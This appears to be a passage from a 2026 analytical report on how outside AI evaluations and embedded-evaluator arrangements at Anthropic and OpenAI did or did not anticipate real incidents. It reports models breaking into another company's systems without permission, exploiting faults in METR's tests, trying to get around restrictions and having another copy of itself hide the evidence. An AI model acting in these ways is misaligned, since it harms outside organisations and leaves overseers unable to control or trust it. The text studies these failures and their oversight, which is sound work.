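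AISI had already reported in April that a model could carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network when instructed to. The models in the incidents may not have been the ones AISI tested, but after that report nobody should have been surprised that a leading model could break into a computer system.

The tests had given less warning of the behaviour. AISI's simulation could hardly reveal whether a model would attack without permission, because the testers had given it permission. METR's June report came closer to a warning. It described a model that exploited faults in METR's tests, and mentioned incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had tried to get around restrictions or to have another copy of itself hide the evidence. A reader could have inferred that such a model might also break rules outside a test. But METR had observed cheating inside its own test environment, which is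 very different from an attack on another company.

Neither test gave a capable model both a hard task and a tempting target that it had no permission to attack. The published evidence therefore indicated the capability clearly and the misbehaviour partly, but it didn't show that a model would use that capability to misbehave. METR had concentrated on capability, which it thought was the more important limit on catastrophic risk from the models of the time. It was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't refute that argument, which is about catastrophic misalignment, but it does show that a company can be good at noticing bad behaviour and still fail to stop it before it harms outsiders.

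Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no outside test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in this conclusion because it had already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. The point about timing is still right, because outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release, whereas its developer had been running it for longer and with fewer restrictions. A test of the previous model could have given a hint, but only if people assumed that the next one would behave similarly.

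Outside testers also do too few runs to catch rare behaviour. Suppose a model leaves its test environment once in every 10,000 runs (again an invented figure). Testers who do 100 runs have a 1% chance of seeing it, while a company that does a million should expect about 100 cases. If the testers see nothing in 100 runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%.

Incidents prove that something can happen on a real system, which no simulation can do, but like reports of criminals using AI, they don't show how often it happens. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if the court accepts that number, nobody can calculate a rate from it unless OpenAI also discloses how many runs it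 made. The incidents that Tom's Guide describes also happened during cybersecurity tests, so they are weak evidence of what the same models do in ordinary use, such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

### Which way the tests err

A simulated network with no defenders can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests probably now need live defenders, because models have become too capable for simpler tests. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that beats a weak team may lose to a better one, so even tests with defenders won't give a single answer. AISI has said it will add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulated networks.

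Token limits, simple software around the model and limited access all tend to make tests understate what a model can do. A tester who has a model only briefly may also miss a better version. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed within weeks, although no new model was released.

These errors apply to different questions, so they don't simply cancel. The published results of 2026 were probably too low for a small network with poor security, because the obstacles AISI removed would mostly be absent there too, and the models' performance was still improving when they reached the token limit. The same results could be far too high for a well-defended company, but the incidents don't settle this, because one successful break-in doesn't show how well most organisations would have resisted.

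### What outside evaluators could see before the pledges

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. Outside testers have gradually gained deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

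For the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, to a version without some of its safeguards, and to the model's reasoning. It also shared information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

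Money could also influence evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free access and tokens. Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, a consulting firm it named as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine.

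### After the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Later that month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside evaluation.

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The terms come from two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

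| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Only employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can withhold | It can ask METR to remove narrow categories from reports, such as customer data and model architecture | It can keep information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and limit the evidence Apollo publishes |
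| Can the evaluators explain the limits publicly? | Yes | Yes |

METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, which has the lowest level, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that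 the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since employees can normally talk to colleagues without prior approval. He also notes that Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, whose own researchers are its main audience.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, whatever the written terms allow.

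METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic shows what deeper access can add. METR had access to internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. It found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The investigation began before the September pledges, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that it is separate from them.

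METR also disagreed with Anthropic on one point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public version of the risk report would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

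Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. The evaluators had much closer access to the evidence, but the public still had to rely on other people's judgement, even if it was no longer only the company's. METR could also list the kinds of evidence it had been unable to discuss.

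Apollo may find it harder to reach any judgement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions, so readers should be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look for one.
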